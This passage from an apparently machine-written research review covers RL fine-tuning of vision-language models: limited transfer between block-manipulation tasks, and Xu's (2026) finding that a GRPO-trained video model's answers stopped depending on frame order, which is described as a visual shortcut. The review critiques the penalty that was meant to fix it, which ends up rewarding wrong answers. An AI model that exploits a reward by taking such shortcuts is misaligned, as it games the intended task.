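| Lift a block onto the tower | −0.26 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 17.3 |

The models nearly mastered the tasks they were trained on. Some of the skill carried over to tasks that used the same pictures, but very little to tasks with different pictures. The model that perfectly centered blocks on top of a tower scored below zero at centering blocks on the floor, even though both tasks require the same sideways correction, only over different ranges of distances.

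Some of these low scores come from the answer format. The model trained to lift blocks had learned to reply with two numbers, and often did so when the task required one. Counting only its valid answers raises its score for centering floor blocks from 5.4 to 12.8. A version trained on correct answers scored 19.3 on the same test, so learning by trial and error gave no advantage.

The researchers could also read a tower's stability from the models' internal activations, even when the models did badly on a new task. The training had failed to connect this information to new kinds of answer. The improvements in NewtonRewards carried over better to new heights and slopes, but the paper tested only the five motions used in training.

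In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained the same VLM with GRPO to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The reward was 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.1 for the correct format. During training, Xu repeatedly tested the model on new videos, both in their normal order and with the frames shuffled. At first, about 75% to 78% of its answers stayed the same after shuffling. Between roughly the 16th and 24th training steps, that share rose to 91%, and the same jump occurred in a second run.

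Xu calls this a visual shortcut and says that the model had stopped watching. The test supports only the narrower claim that the answers depended less on the order of the frames. Shuffling doesn't change what each frame shows, so the model may still have used that content. After training, it answered 82% of the questions correctly, and most of those answers stayed correct when the frames were shuffled. Many of the questions could evidently be answered without knowing what happened first, so a reward that scored answers correctly gave the model little incentive to track the order.

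Xu then subtracted a penalty whenever an answer was correct but stayed the same after shuffling. A penalty of 1 reduced unchanged answers to 67%, and a penalty of 2 reduced them to 48%. But accuracy also fell, from 82% to 61% and then to 55%. The penalty worked better when it started before the jump than after it.

Xu takes the lost accuracy as a sign that the shortcut had inflated the original score. The penalty may also have lowered accuracy. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer that doesn't depend on frame order gets a reward of 0.9 + 0.1 − 1, or zero, while a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. The model therefore got more reward for answering such questions wrong. It would be safer to use questions whose correct answer changes when the events are reordered, and to reward the model for answering both versions correctly.
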